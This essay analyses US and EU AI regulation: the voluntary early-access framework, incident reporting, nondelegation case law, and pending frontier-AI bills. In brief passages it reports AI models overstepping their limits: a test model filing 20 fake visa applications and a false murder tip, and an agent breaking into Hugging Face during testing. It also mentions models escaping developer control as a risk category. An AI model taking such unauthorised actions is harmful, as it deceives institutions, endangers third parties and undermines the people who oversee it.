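Section 3 told the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to work with other agencies on two projects within 60 days. The first was a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's codebreaking and cyber-intelligence agency, would use it to decide which models were "covered frontier models".

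The second was the voluntary framework for giving officials up to 30 days' early access to a model. A developer could ask the government whether its model was covered, and could help choose the trusted partners that would receive the model next. Those partners were supposed to use it to strengthen critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that the period was 90 days in an earlier draft.

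The order set no penalty for a developer that refused, and it disclaimed any mandatory licence. But section 5 preserved the powers that agencies hold under other laws, so the Commerce Department could block Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later without breaching the order.

#### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, officials went through a draft AI model evaluation framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, but the White House decided not to publish it, so the public didn't know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, objected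 to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

There are good reasons to keep some of the framework secret. A published hacking benchmark would help developers train their models to pass it, and might show foreign governments which weaknesses worry the NSA. But these reasons don't justify keeping all of it secret, because officials could publish the deadlines, the way to appeal against a decision and the protections for trade secrets without revealing any test questions.

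Secrecy would also make the framework legally harder to enforce. Under the APA's section on public information, an agency generally can't use a rule against someone if it should have published the rule but didn't, unless that person had actual notice of its terms. The companies at the August meeting probably had notice, but a start-up that wasn't invited could argue that it had never seen the thresholds it was accused of crossing.

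#### Is the framework really voluntary?

A developer that wanted to challenge the framework would compare it with OSHA's safety programme. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggests that taking part may be close to "de facto mandatory", because a company that refuses risks closer scrutiny on national security and damage to its reputation. Days after the export-control order against Anthropic, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the government had created exactly the licensing regime it had just said it was not creating. In July the head of the export-control bureau publicly reminded developers that it had tools it could use if they didn't follow the voluntary process.

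I don't think this is enough to win under the 1999 decision. OSHA had put its threat in writing and left inspectors no choice, while no known document commits the government to act against every developer that refuses early access. The Anthropic case is also an awkward example because the company had worked with officials to test Fable 5 before releasing it, and they blocked the model anyway. So refusal can't have triggered the block, and taking part didn't reliably protect Anthropic.

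The unpublished framework could contain a clearer threat, such as an automatic export-control review for developers who refuse, which would make the comparison with OSHA much stronger. The government might then rely on the exemption for military functions, since the NSA is part of the Pentagon. That exemption could plausibly cover a secret benchmark for cyber weapons, but it would be harder to apply to the release date of a commercial chatbot.

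Someone would also have to sue. The companies that agreed to the framework have little reason to, and a company that refused might not want to draw attention to itself. A trade association could sue on its members' behalf, as the Chamber of Commerce did in 1999. In that case, OSHA argued that employers suffered no injury without a legal penalty, and the court rejected that argument too.

### Did the White House make incident reporting mandatory?

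In October 2026 the administration told AI companies that reporting was an obligation, after starting with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The one-page accord commits them to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside audit and a board review, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

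On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).

Anthropic's disclosures soon gave the Force a reason to act. On 8 October the company told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic also disclosed a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. On 9 October the news site Axios published a statement in which the Force said that AI companies have a national security obligation to disclose security incidents and repair the damage (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident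 reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

The Force also expected companies to report every incident immediately and cooperate with federal and state police, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The Force warned that it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes another part of the warning: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

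The Force set no penalty, described no way of enforcing the duty and doesn't appear to have cited a statute. The published accounts also don't explain what counts as an incident or what happens to the reports. A company trying to comply wouldn't know whether to report a model that had merely ignored an instruction. NHTSA's crash order, by contrast, lists the types of crash to report, sets a deadline for each and rests on a statute that lets the agency order reports.

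The statement would therefore probably fail as a legislative rule, because Congress doesn't appear to have given the Force power to make rules for AI companies and the Force didn't consult the public. Even an agency with that power would have had to consult the public, because a new duty to report incidents and repair damage is plainly substantive rather than procedural. The Force might reply that the APA doesn't apply to it because it only advises the president. That could prevent a lawsuit under the APA, but advisers have no general power to fine a company that ignores them.

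Some companies may have to report the same incident under other laws or contracts. For example, a military contractor may have promised to tell the Pentagon about breaches. Congress also created a federal duty of this sort in 2022, when it passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours. It told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to settle the details by rule, and the agency published a proposal for comment in April 2024. That law is mainly about attacks on the companies that report, so it wouldn't fully cover a developer whose model has attacked somebody else.

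#### What changed in November?

The White House does not appear to have added a statute, a definition of an incident or a penalty to the October statement. The main change came from the Justice Department, which announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, a memorandum dated 13 October makes the task force responsible for coordinating criminal and civil cases involving AI and for serving as the department's main contact with the White House group. The task force will also develop guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct and judging companies' compliance measures.

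Prosecutors can't charge a company with ignoring the October statement, so they would need another offence, such as computer fraud or lying to federal officials. Hiding an incident can be criminal even where failing to report it wouldn't be. In 2022 a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, after he concealed a data breach from the FTC, which was already investigating the company. A developer that says nothing after an incident takes less risk than one that deletes the logs or misleads an investigator.

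The task force could still make companies more willing to report. Prosecutors often treat a company more leniently if it comes forward early, and the new guidance might extend that practice to AI incidents. A developer's lawyers would then advise it to report a serious incident to the government even though no statute required it to.

On 10 November Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make early access compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to the most powerful models before release, along with information about their safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to review them, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. The bill would have the Commerce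 Department write the detailed regulations, which would normally require notice and comment.

### How much can pressure achieve?

Voluntary requests have given the government a great deal. A month before the June order, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the president probably couldn't force developers into a review but didn't need to. A company that skipped federal testing and then released a model used in a wave of cyberattacks would face terrible publicity and perhaps a much stricter law. OpenAI even asked for compulsory testing of the most powerful models on the day of the order, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, which noted that such a rule would favour large companies over smaller rivals.

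Pressure is also quicker than making a rule. The White House produced its framework about two months after the June order, while the scanner rule took almost five years after the court told the agency to consult. That speed is a serious advantage in a field where a model can be out of date within months.

But even when the government acts quickly, developers may not report promptly. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications in October, although the model had sent the first one in May. Anthropic had only found these incidents in late September, so a reporting deadline alone might not have helped. A duty to monitor models during testing and report the findings would have been more likely to expose the problem sooner. The October statement doesn't appear to have included such a duty.

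Pressure also affects developers unevenly. A developer that sells to the Pentagon, has many foreign customers or depends on investors' goodwill has strong reasons to cooperate, while one that releases its weights for free and has no government contracts has fewer. Officials may also press a company they dislike harder than a rival with a similar model, which is difficult to prove without a published standard. A rule made after notice and comment would at least give the company such a standard to hold the agency to.

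Voluntary promises can gain some legal force once companies make them in public. The FTC can act against businesses that deceive consumers, so it could pursue a developer that advertises its compliance with the accord and then ignores it. The commission would have to prove that the company misled its customers about something that mattered to them. A broken promise to the White House might not meet that test, especially if the company had promised only to try.

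In December the six companies in the accord agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and said they would "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A company that misses either date will have to explain itself to the White House, but no agency can fine it for that alone.

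## How much rule-making power may Congress hand over, and to whom?

Congress could replace the White House's voluntary accord with an enabling act that requires developers to test their models. A developer could challenge the act by arguing that Congress had given away too much power. Article I of the Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not give that power to others.

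Courts almost never accept the argument that Congress has handed over too much power. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. But judges also consider the nondelegation doctrine when they interpret vague statutes, so a badly drafted AI law could lose some of its force even if no court struck it down. Courts apply a stricter version of the doctrine to private bodies, and two of the three main AI bills in Congress rely on private organisations to check models.

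### From Kentucky debts to the intelligible principle

In *Wayman v. Southard* (1825), debtors in Kentucky objected to how a federal court was collecting what they owed. State law would have let them delay payment for two years unless the creditor accepted notes from certain Kentucky banks. Congress had allowed federal judges to adjust their procedures for collecting debts, and the debtors said this gave judges legislative power.

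Chief Justice Marshall disagreed. He distinguished "important subjects", which the legislature must regulate entirely by itself, from less important ones, where it can make a general provision and let others "fill up the details". He put collecting a debt in the second group. Neither Marshall nor the court since then has said exactly where the line between the two falls.

The modern test comes from *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). A 1922 law required the president to adjust import duties by up to 50% to offset differences between American and foreign production costs. President Coolidge used it to raise the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. An importer sued, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law because Congress had set the purpose of the adjustments, which gave the president an "intelligible principle" to follow in calculating them.

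Under this test, the Supreme Court explained in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Congress must make clear the general policy an agency has to pursue and the limits of its power. Courts and the public should also be able to tell whether the agency has followed the law. Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. It can say little when it lets an agency define a "country elevator" for storing grain, but it must say more about rules that affect the whole economy.

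Both provisions the court struck down were in the National Industrial Recovery Act, a response to the Great Depression. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the court considered a section that let the president ban shipments of oil produced above state quotas, without specifying when or why he should. In *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, a Brooklyn poultry business had broken a "code of fair competition" for its trade. The act let the president approve such codes for almost any industry, usually after trade groups had drafted them, with little guidance beyond the general goal of economic recovery.

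The court has since accepted very broad instructions, letting agencies regulate in the "public interest", set "just and reasonable" rates and choose air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". Judges find enough guidance in these phrases by reading them alongside the rest of the statute. In a 1943 case about the FCC's radio rules, for example, the court held that "public interest" took its meaning from the purposes of the Communications Act and did not cover everything the FCC thought was good for the country.

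#### An expert commission on prison sentences

*Mistretta v. United States* (1989) is probably the best precedent for an expert AI regulator. Congress had created the US Sentencing Commission, with seven voting members including at least three federal judges, to write guidelines that judges had to follow. John Mistretta, who had pleaded guilty in a cocaine case, argued that Congress should have made such decisions itself.

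The court rejected this argument by eight votes to one. Congress had told the commission what sentences were for and which facts about offences and offenders to consider. It had also limited the gap between the top and bottom of each prison range to 25% or six months, whichever was greater. The commission still had to make difficult choices about how severely to punish each crime, but the majority thought Congress "simply cannot do its job" without delegating this sort of work.

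Justice Scalia, the lone dissenter, thought the guidance was adequate but objected that the commission did nothing except make rules. He called it "a sort of junior-varsity Congress". Congress could avoid that objection for AI by giving rule-making power to an agency that also enforces the rules, as all three of the main bills appear to do.

#### The revival that didn't happen

Opponents of broad delegation had their best chance in decades to limit it in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). A 2006 law made sex offenders register, but let the attorney general specify how it applied to about half a million people convicted before it passed. Four justices upheld the law because they read it as requiring the attorney general to register these people as soon as feasible, which left him little discretion. Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote but said he was willing to reconsider the Court's approach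 to delegation in a later case.

Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas. He thought Congress must make the policy decisions whenever it regulates private conduct, and may leave officials only to fill in details or find facts. Justice Kavanaugh had not taken part, but later that year he called for further consideration of Gorsuch's argument. Five justices therefore seemed open to a stricter test.

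### The phone-bill case of 2025

The next big test was *Consumers' Research*. Congress wanted everyone in the United States to have affordable communications, including people in remote areas who might be unprofitable to serve. In 1996 it required carriers to contribute to a fund that subsidises services for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The FCC runs the fund with help from a private non-profit company, the Universal Service Administrative Company.

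Every quarter, the FCC divides the fund's expected costs by the carriers' expected revenue. If the result is 25%, a carrier that expects to earn $100 million must pay $25 million, and it can pass the cost on to its customers. For the first quarter of 2022 the figure was 25.2%. Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, asked the FCC to set it at zero and then sued.

The group argued that the contributions were a tax and that Congress must set a number, such as a rate or a cap, for any tax. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the group on a different theory. It doubted that either Congress's delegation to the FCC or the FCC's use of the private company was constitutional, and held that the combination was unconstitutional even if each was constitutional on its own.

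On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority, which included Roberts and Kavanaugh. She said the court had twice refused to create a special rule for taxes, and that a numerical cap could be worthless. A law letting the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion would pass the group's test but leave the FCC with almost unlimited power.

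The majority asked how much money the FCC could raise and how it could spend it. The statute says contributions must be "sufficient", which Kagan read as both a minimum and a maximum. An agency told to raise a sufficient amount isn't following that instruction if it raises far more than it needs. The FCC could spend the money only on certain groups, and only on services that were affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already used by most households.

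Consumers' Research also objected that the statute calls universal service an "evolving level" of service, which the FCC redefines from time to time. Kagan thought Congress had little choice, because a programme that promised every home a landline would now be obsolete. The FCC could change which services it paid for, but not the criteria for choosing them. This part of the decision is the most useful for AI, because it lets Congress write a lasting standard and leave an agency to apply it to technology that doesn't exist yet.

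#### What the other justices thought

Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the majority but added his own points, which the Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) summarises. He thought the major questions doctrine and the end of *Chevron* deference had dealt with many of the worries about broad delegation, and that Congress had more freedom to delegate in national security and foreign affairs. His main concern was delegation to independent agencies, whose leaders the president couldn't dismiss at will. Justice Jackson wrote briefly to question whether the Constitution sets a separate limit on delegation to private bodies.

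Gorsuch dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He argued that Congress had always set the rate when it let officials impose domestic taxes, and that "universal service" was too vague to limit the tax as a rate would. In his view, the majority had saved the statute by rewriting it. He pointed out that the FCC itself had not treated all of the criteria as mandatory, and that two other provisions let it fund "additional" and "advanced" services without meeting them. Kagan answered that nobody had challenged those two provisions separately, so a future plaintiff still could.

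Gorsuch's objection that the majority rewrote the statute is somewhat persuasive. The statute directs the FCC to "consider" the criteria, and the majority turned this into a requirement to satisfy them. But that reading also helps anyone who wants to restrain the FCC, because the commission is now bound by it.

### What does this mean for the powers agencies already have?

In the tariff case of February 2026, the Supreme Court again read a statute narrowly, which let it avoid the constitutional question of whether Congress could have delegated an unlimited power to set tariffs. Three months earlier, the Harvard Law Review had suggested that opponents of the tariffs might win five votes more easily with an argument about the statute's meaning than with a constitutional one.

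A developer facing a demand under an older statute would be wise to argue the same way. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act and section 6(b) of the FTC Act mostly let the government collect information, and the purpose of each limits what officials can ask for. Export-control law gives the government much more power over a company's business, but Kavanaugh and Gorsuch have said that delegation raises fewer problems in foreign affairs. None of these laws is likely to fail for lack of an intelligible principle. A judge uneasy about how an agency had used one would probably decide that the statute didn't authorize that use.

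### Why private bodies face a stricter limit

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court considered a law that let some coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the companies making the rules had interests opposed to those of the companies that had to obey them.

Congress passed a new law under which boards of coal companies could only propose minimum prices. A government agency then approved, rejected or changed them. The court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the agency's authority.

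Consumers' Research used *Carter Coal* to challenge the role of the private company that helps run the phone fund. The Supreme Court thought the arrangement was much closer to the 1940 case. The company estimates the fund's costs, but the FCC appoints its board, approves its budget, checks its estimates and sets the final figure. The company may not make policy and must ask the FCC for guidance when a rule is unclear. Anyone who disagrees with its decisions can ask the FCC for a fresh review.

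The group also complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's estimates. The majority replied that the estimates can't take effect without the FCC's approval, and that how readily the FCC approves them doesn't matter. That reasoning would help a small AI regulator that usually accepted its evaluators' advice because it lacked the staff to repeat their tests.

#### The horse-racing cases

Courts have found it harder to agree about private rule-making in horse racing. In 2020 Congress let a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the act, even if it thought the rule unwise. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit struck down the arrangement because the private authority made the final decisions on policy.

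Congress fixed this within weeks by letting the FTC add to, change or cancel the rules. The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended act in 2023, reasoning that the FTC could use its new rule-making power to control enforcement too. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit agreed that the rule-making part was now lawful but struck down the enforcement part, because the authority could investigate people, search their premises and penalise them before the FTC had any say. The Eighth Circuit sided with the authority later that year. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*.

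A private AI evaluator might have any of several roles:

| What the private body does | Would it survive a challenge? |
|---|---|
| Tests a model and gives the agency the results | Yes |
| Advises the agency to block a model, and the agency decides | Yes, even if the agency nearly always agrees |
| Writes a safety standard that the agency reviews and adopts | Yes |
| Changes that standard later, with the new version binding developers automatically | Probably not |
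| Investigates and fines developers, with agency review only afterwards | Uncertain |
| Decides alone whether a developer may release a model | Probably not |

The fourth row would affect private standards bodies such as ISO. An agency could require developers to follow an ISO standard on AI testing after considering it and taking public comments. If the rule also covered whatever ISO published in future, ISO could change American law without any official's approval. Federal publishing rules guard against this by limiting an agency to the edition it has approved. To adopt a new edition, the agency would have to amend its rule, which is slow but keeps the decision with the government.

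### Would the AI bills of 2026 pass?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on advanced AI before Congress. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how much they leave the regulator to decide.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced this bill in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows it waiting in committee. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that, according to a summary she published in November, the revised bill would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal law does.

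The July text, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is fairly clear about which risks the regulator would address. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

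The bill also limits its reach to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts most of the duties on companies with large revenues and AI budgets. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise these thresholds but not lower them. The law therefore wouldn't cover a developer like Pell, the invented company whose smaller model could break into well-defended networks, however dangerous its model was. That gap weakens the policy, but the law would be easier to defend in court because Congress would have fixed the outer limit itself.

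The bill would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the under secretary. The organisation would report at least every six months on whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each.

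A challenger would probably attack this definition. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an attack that kills 10,000 people, or one expected death. If the model will also probably speed up a treatment that saves 100 lives, it passes easily. But if its main benefit is saving $2 billion on software, the bill has no rule for weighing the money against the death. It also leaves open whether profits count as a benefit, and whether people who gain nothing from a model should bear its risks. A developer could argue that Congress had left the hardest decision to someone else.

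Under *Consumers' Research* that argument would probably fail. Weighing benefits against risks is no vaguer than regulating in the "public interest", and the definition of catastrophic risk is detailed. The fees would be safe too, because the bill requires the under secretary to charge large developers fees "sufficient" to cover the cost of registering them, and the Supreme Court approved the same word for the phone fund. Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito might be less forgiving about the definition of acceptable risk, since they want Congress to settle the policy.

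The private verifiers create a second weakness. They would propose their own tests, subject to the under secretary's approval, and then apply the benefit-and-risk standard, which requires much more judgement than adding up phone companies' revenues. Unlike the phone fund's rules, the bill's section on verification also gives developers no appeal to the agency in charge, here the Commerce Department.

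But a verifier couldn't order a developer to do anything under that section. It would recommend changes, and the developer would have 14 days to say what it planned to do about them. If the verifier saw an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary would decide whether to act. This arrangement closely follows the 1940 coal case. The verifiers would also have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, which addresses the complaint in *Carter Coal* about companies regulating their rivals.

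The main danger is an unclear clause that requires the under secretary to make rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action". The clause may refer only to corrections by the verifiers themselves. But if the under secretary used it to make developers follow every recommendation from the verifiers, these private bodies would in effect be giving orders. Congress could prevent this by requiring an official to review a recommendation before it became binding.

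The bill's greatest power would let the secretary stop a company from developing, releasing or even internally using a model that presented an "imminent" catastrophic risk. This trigger is awkwardly worded, because the risk must be present or impending, but the disaster itself need not be. A developer could argue that almost any powerful model qualifies. But the secretary would have to put the evidence and reasons for a final order in writing and state what would end the order. A court would probably uphold the clause and insist on real evidence of urgency.

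A developer might combine its two complaints, arguing that the bill gives the department vague instructions and then lets private companies do much of the work. The Fifth Circuit accepted that kind of argument in the phone case, but the Supreme Court rejected it, saying that two claims that fail separately can't succeed by being combined.

#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. According to Hashim and colleagues, this requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, and the bill would also rely on independent verification organisations.

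The Constitution allows Congress to let an agency license an industry. The FCC has licensed radio stations for decades under the "public interest" standard. A challenger would therefore attack the test for approval, and would check whether the bill sets criteria for granting a license as well as for refusing one. A bill that let officials refuse any model they considered unsafe, without defining "unsafe," would be much easier to attack than one tied to harms like those in the FRONTIER Act.

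The verifiers would also matter more in a licensing system. If an official considered a verifier's report and then decided whether to grant the license, the arrangement would be lawful. If a failed test automatically kept a model off the market, whether that was lawful would depend on who had chosen the test and the pass mark. The regulator could safely choose both and leave the verifier to run the test.

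#### The SAFE AI Act

The strongest proposal is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy (a Republican). They announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Since the testers would be officials, the limits on delegating power to private bodies would hardly apply.

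The clause most open to attack is about the pace of AI progress. Hashim and colleagues report that the government's AI testing centre could make companies adhere to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to limits on what they put into developing models. In effect, the centre could ban fully automated AI research. Because so much of the economy depends on AI, a court would want Congress to give considerable guidance on how to use this power. A developer would argue that whether to slow the technology down, and by how much, is the sort of important subject that Marshall thought a legislature must decide.

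The government could answer that Congress had decided to allow limits and had left experts to calculate them, much as it left the FCC to calculate phone contributions. This would be convincing if the final bill said what the limits were for. For example, Congress might allow a limit only if models were improving faster than evaluators could test them, and require it to be no stricter than necessary to let the evaluators catch up. That would give the clause a minimum and a maximum, like the word "sufficient" in the phone law. If the bill gave only a general aim such as "safety", the clause would still have a reasonable chance of surviving under current precedent, but a judge might read it narrowly.

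### Should experts or elected politicians decide?

The case for broad delegation starts with how quickly AI changes. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes an "uphill battle" for a Congress that legislates in small steps while the technology changes quickly. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing expert verifiers and leaving detailed technical standards out of the statute, because models' capabilities and the best ways to manage them change. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) similarly argued for an earlier draft on the grounds that private verifiers are more agile than a federal regulator.

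Another bill shows how easily lawmakers can get the details wrong. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the software platform Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might miss the sort of event that prompted it. An agency with power to adjust the definition could correct the mistake without waiting for Congress.

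Those who want elected lawmakers to settle the main policy worry about accountability. Voters can remove a representative who accepted too much risk, but not an agency official or a private verifier. Gorsuch complained in his *Consumers' Research* dissent that the Court's weak enforcement of the nondelegation doctrine lets unelected officials make federal law. Expertise also has limits, since a biologist can estimate how much a model would help someone make a virus but has no special authority to decide how much of that danger the public should accept in return for better medicines.

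Many groups calling for strict AI laws want both expert rule-making and a firm decision from Congress. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking Congress to let the government set binding safety standards and to make independent audits compulsory. They left the content of the standards to the regulator but wanted Congress to bar companies from writing their own.

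That division seems sensible. Congress can decide which harms matter, who has to comply, how much danger is acceptable and whether officials may stop a release, because none of those answers has to change with every new model. An agency can choose the tests and update them. The FRONTIER Act mostly works this way, apart from its vague balance of benefits and risks. Lawmakers could improve it by saying which benefits count, or by setting a level of danger that no commercial benefit can justify. Delegated rules can still be slow, since an agency has to go through notice and comment, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

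### Can the experts be independent of the president?

Congress used to protect some regulators from political pressure by letting the president dismiss their leaders only for good cause, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Constitution does not allow this protection for the FTC's commissioners. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the protection. The majority said that an agency exercises executive power when it enforces the law against private parties, and that the president must be able to control that power by dismissing officials at will.

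The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that members of dozens of similar commissions now probably serve at the president's pleasure. The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its distinct history, which an AI commission would not share. The decision largely removes Kavanaugh's objection to delegating power to independent agencies, because very few agencies are still independent.

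None of this would affect the FRONTIER Act's design, because the act gives its regulator no independence. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary for AI security and could reject the under secretary's advice on an emergency order. The president can already dismiss the secretary at any time, so a president who wanted a popular model back on the market could find a secretary who would lift the order.

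A broad delegation to experts is therefore a broad delegation to whoever is president. Gorsuch suggested in his *Slaughter* concurrence that Congress might never have given agencies so much power if it had known they would lose their independence. He added that taking the power back might require enough votes to override a veto. Lawmakers should consider whether they would trust future presidents, as well as the current one, with a power to halt AI development.

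The Congressional Research Service describes some weaker protections against presidential control that Congress can still give an agency. Congress could require the Senate to confirm the agency's leaders, or create a commission with members from both parties and require more than a bare majority for important decisions. It could also impose procedures, such as a duty to publish evidence before acting. But these measures would slow the agency down in an emergency.

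Private verifiers offer another kind of independence, because the president can't dismiss them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could revoke a verifier's licence, but only on grounds set out in the department's rules, such as misleading plans or a loss of independence. But because verifiers are private, they can't have the final say over a model. If a verifier reported that a model was dangerous, a secretary under pressure from the White House could do nothing. The developer would still have to publish the report within 30 days, with trade secrets and security details removed.

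## How do other legal systems limit delegated rules on AI?

The European Union, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom also let officials fill in the details of laws, but their limits differ from those in the United States, where Congress only has to supply an intelligible principle. EU lawmakers must make the essential choices themselves, and a South Korean statute must define the scope of what it delegates. British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament for delegating too much, so they only check whether a minister stayed within the powers it grants.

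### Two kinds of EU rule

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, passed the EU's AI Act in 2024. The Act leaves many details to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

The European Commission can add detail to EU laws in two ways. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law may let it adopt delegated acts, which supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of that law. The law has to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of this power. Article 291 covers implementing acts, which make sure that EU countries apply a law in the same way. Unlike delegated acts, these can't change the law that authorises them, as the Council of the European Union's *Implementing and delegated acts*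 explains.

The treaty doesn't define "essential", but a 2012 judgment helps clarify it. The Council had adopted rules for patrols at the EU's sea borders under a power to add detail to the border code. The rules let guards stop and search ships and take the people on board to another country. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the rules because they involved political choices and could seriously interfere with people's rights, so only the legislature could adopt them.

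### Who can change the computing threshold?

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming), reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. *Article 51* of the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

The European threshold is a tenth of the one in the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule. The American rule would not have covered Pell, the invented company whose hacking model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. But the model is well above the European threshold, which would apply if Pell sold it in the EU. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

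The European Commission can change the threshold by delegated act to keep up with advances such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It says it could adjust the number or add other thresholds. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would probably count as a non-essential change, because the Act would still apply to the most capable models. Lowering it so far that thousands of small companies had to assess systemic risks would be much harder to defend, because lawmakers reserved those duties for the most advanced models.

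The European Parliament and the Council also keep some control over the Commission's delegated acts. Under Article 97 of the EU AI Act, either can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this. It is harder for the US Congress to cancel an agency's rule, because the president can veto its resolution.

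The Commission had not changed the threshold by 27 July 2026, when a set of amendments to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus took effect. The amendments gave the Commission two more powers to adopt delegated acts but left its power over the threshold unchanged.

### Can a code of practice add new duties?

The AI Act describes developers' duties in general terms and encourages developers to follow a code of practice that explains how to comply. Independent experts wrote the first code with comments from about 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

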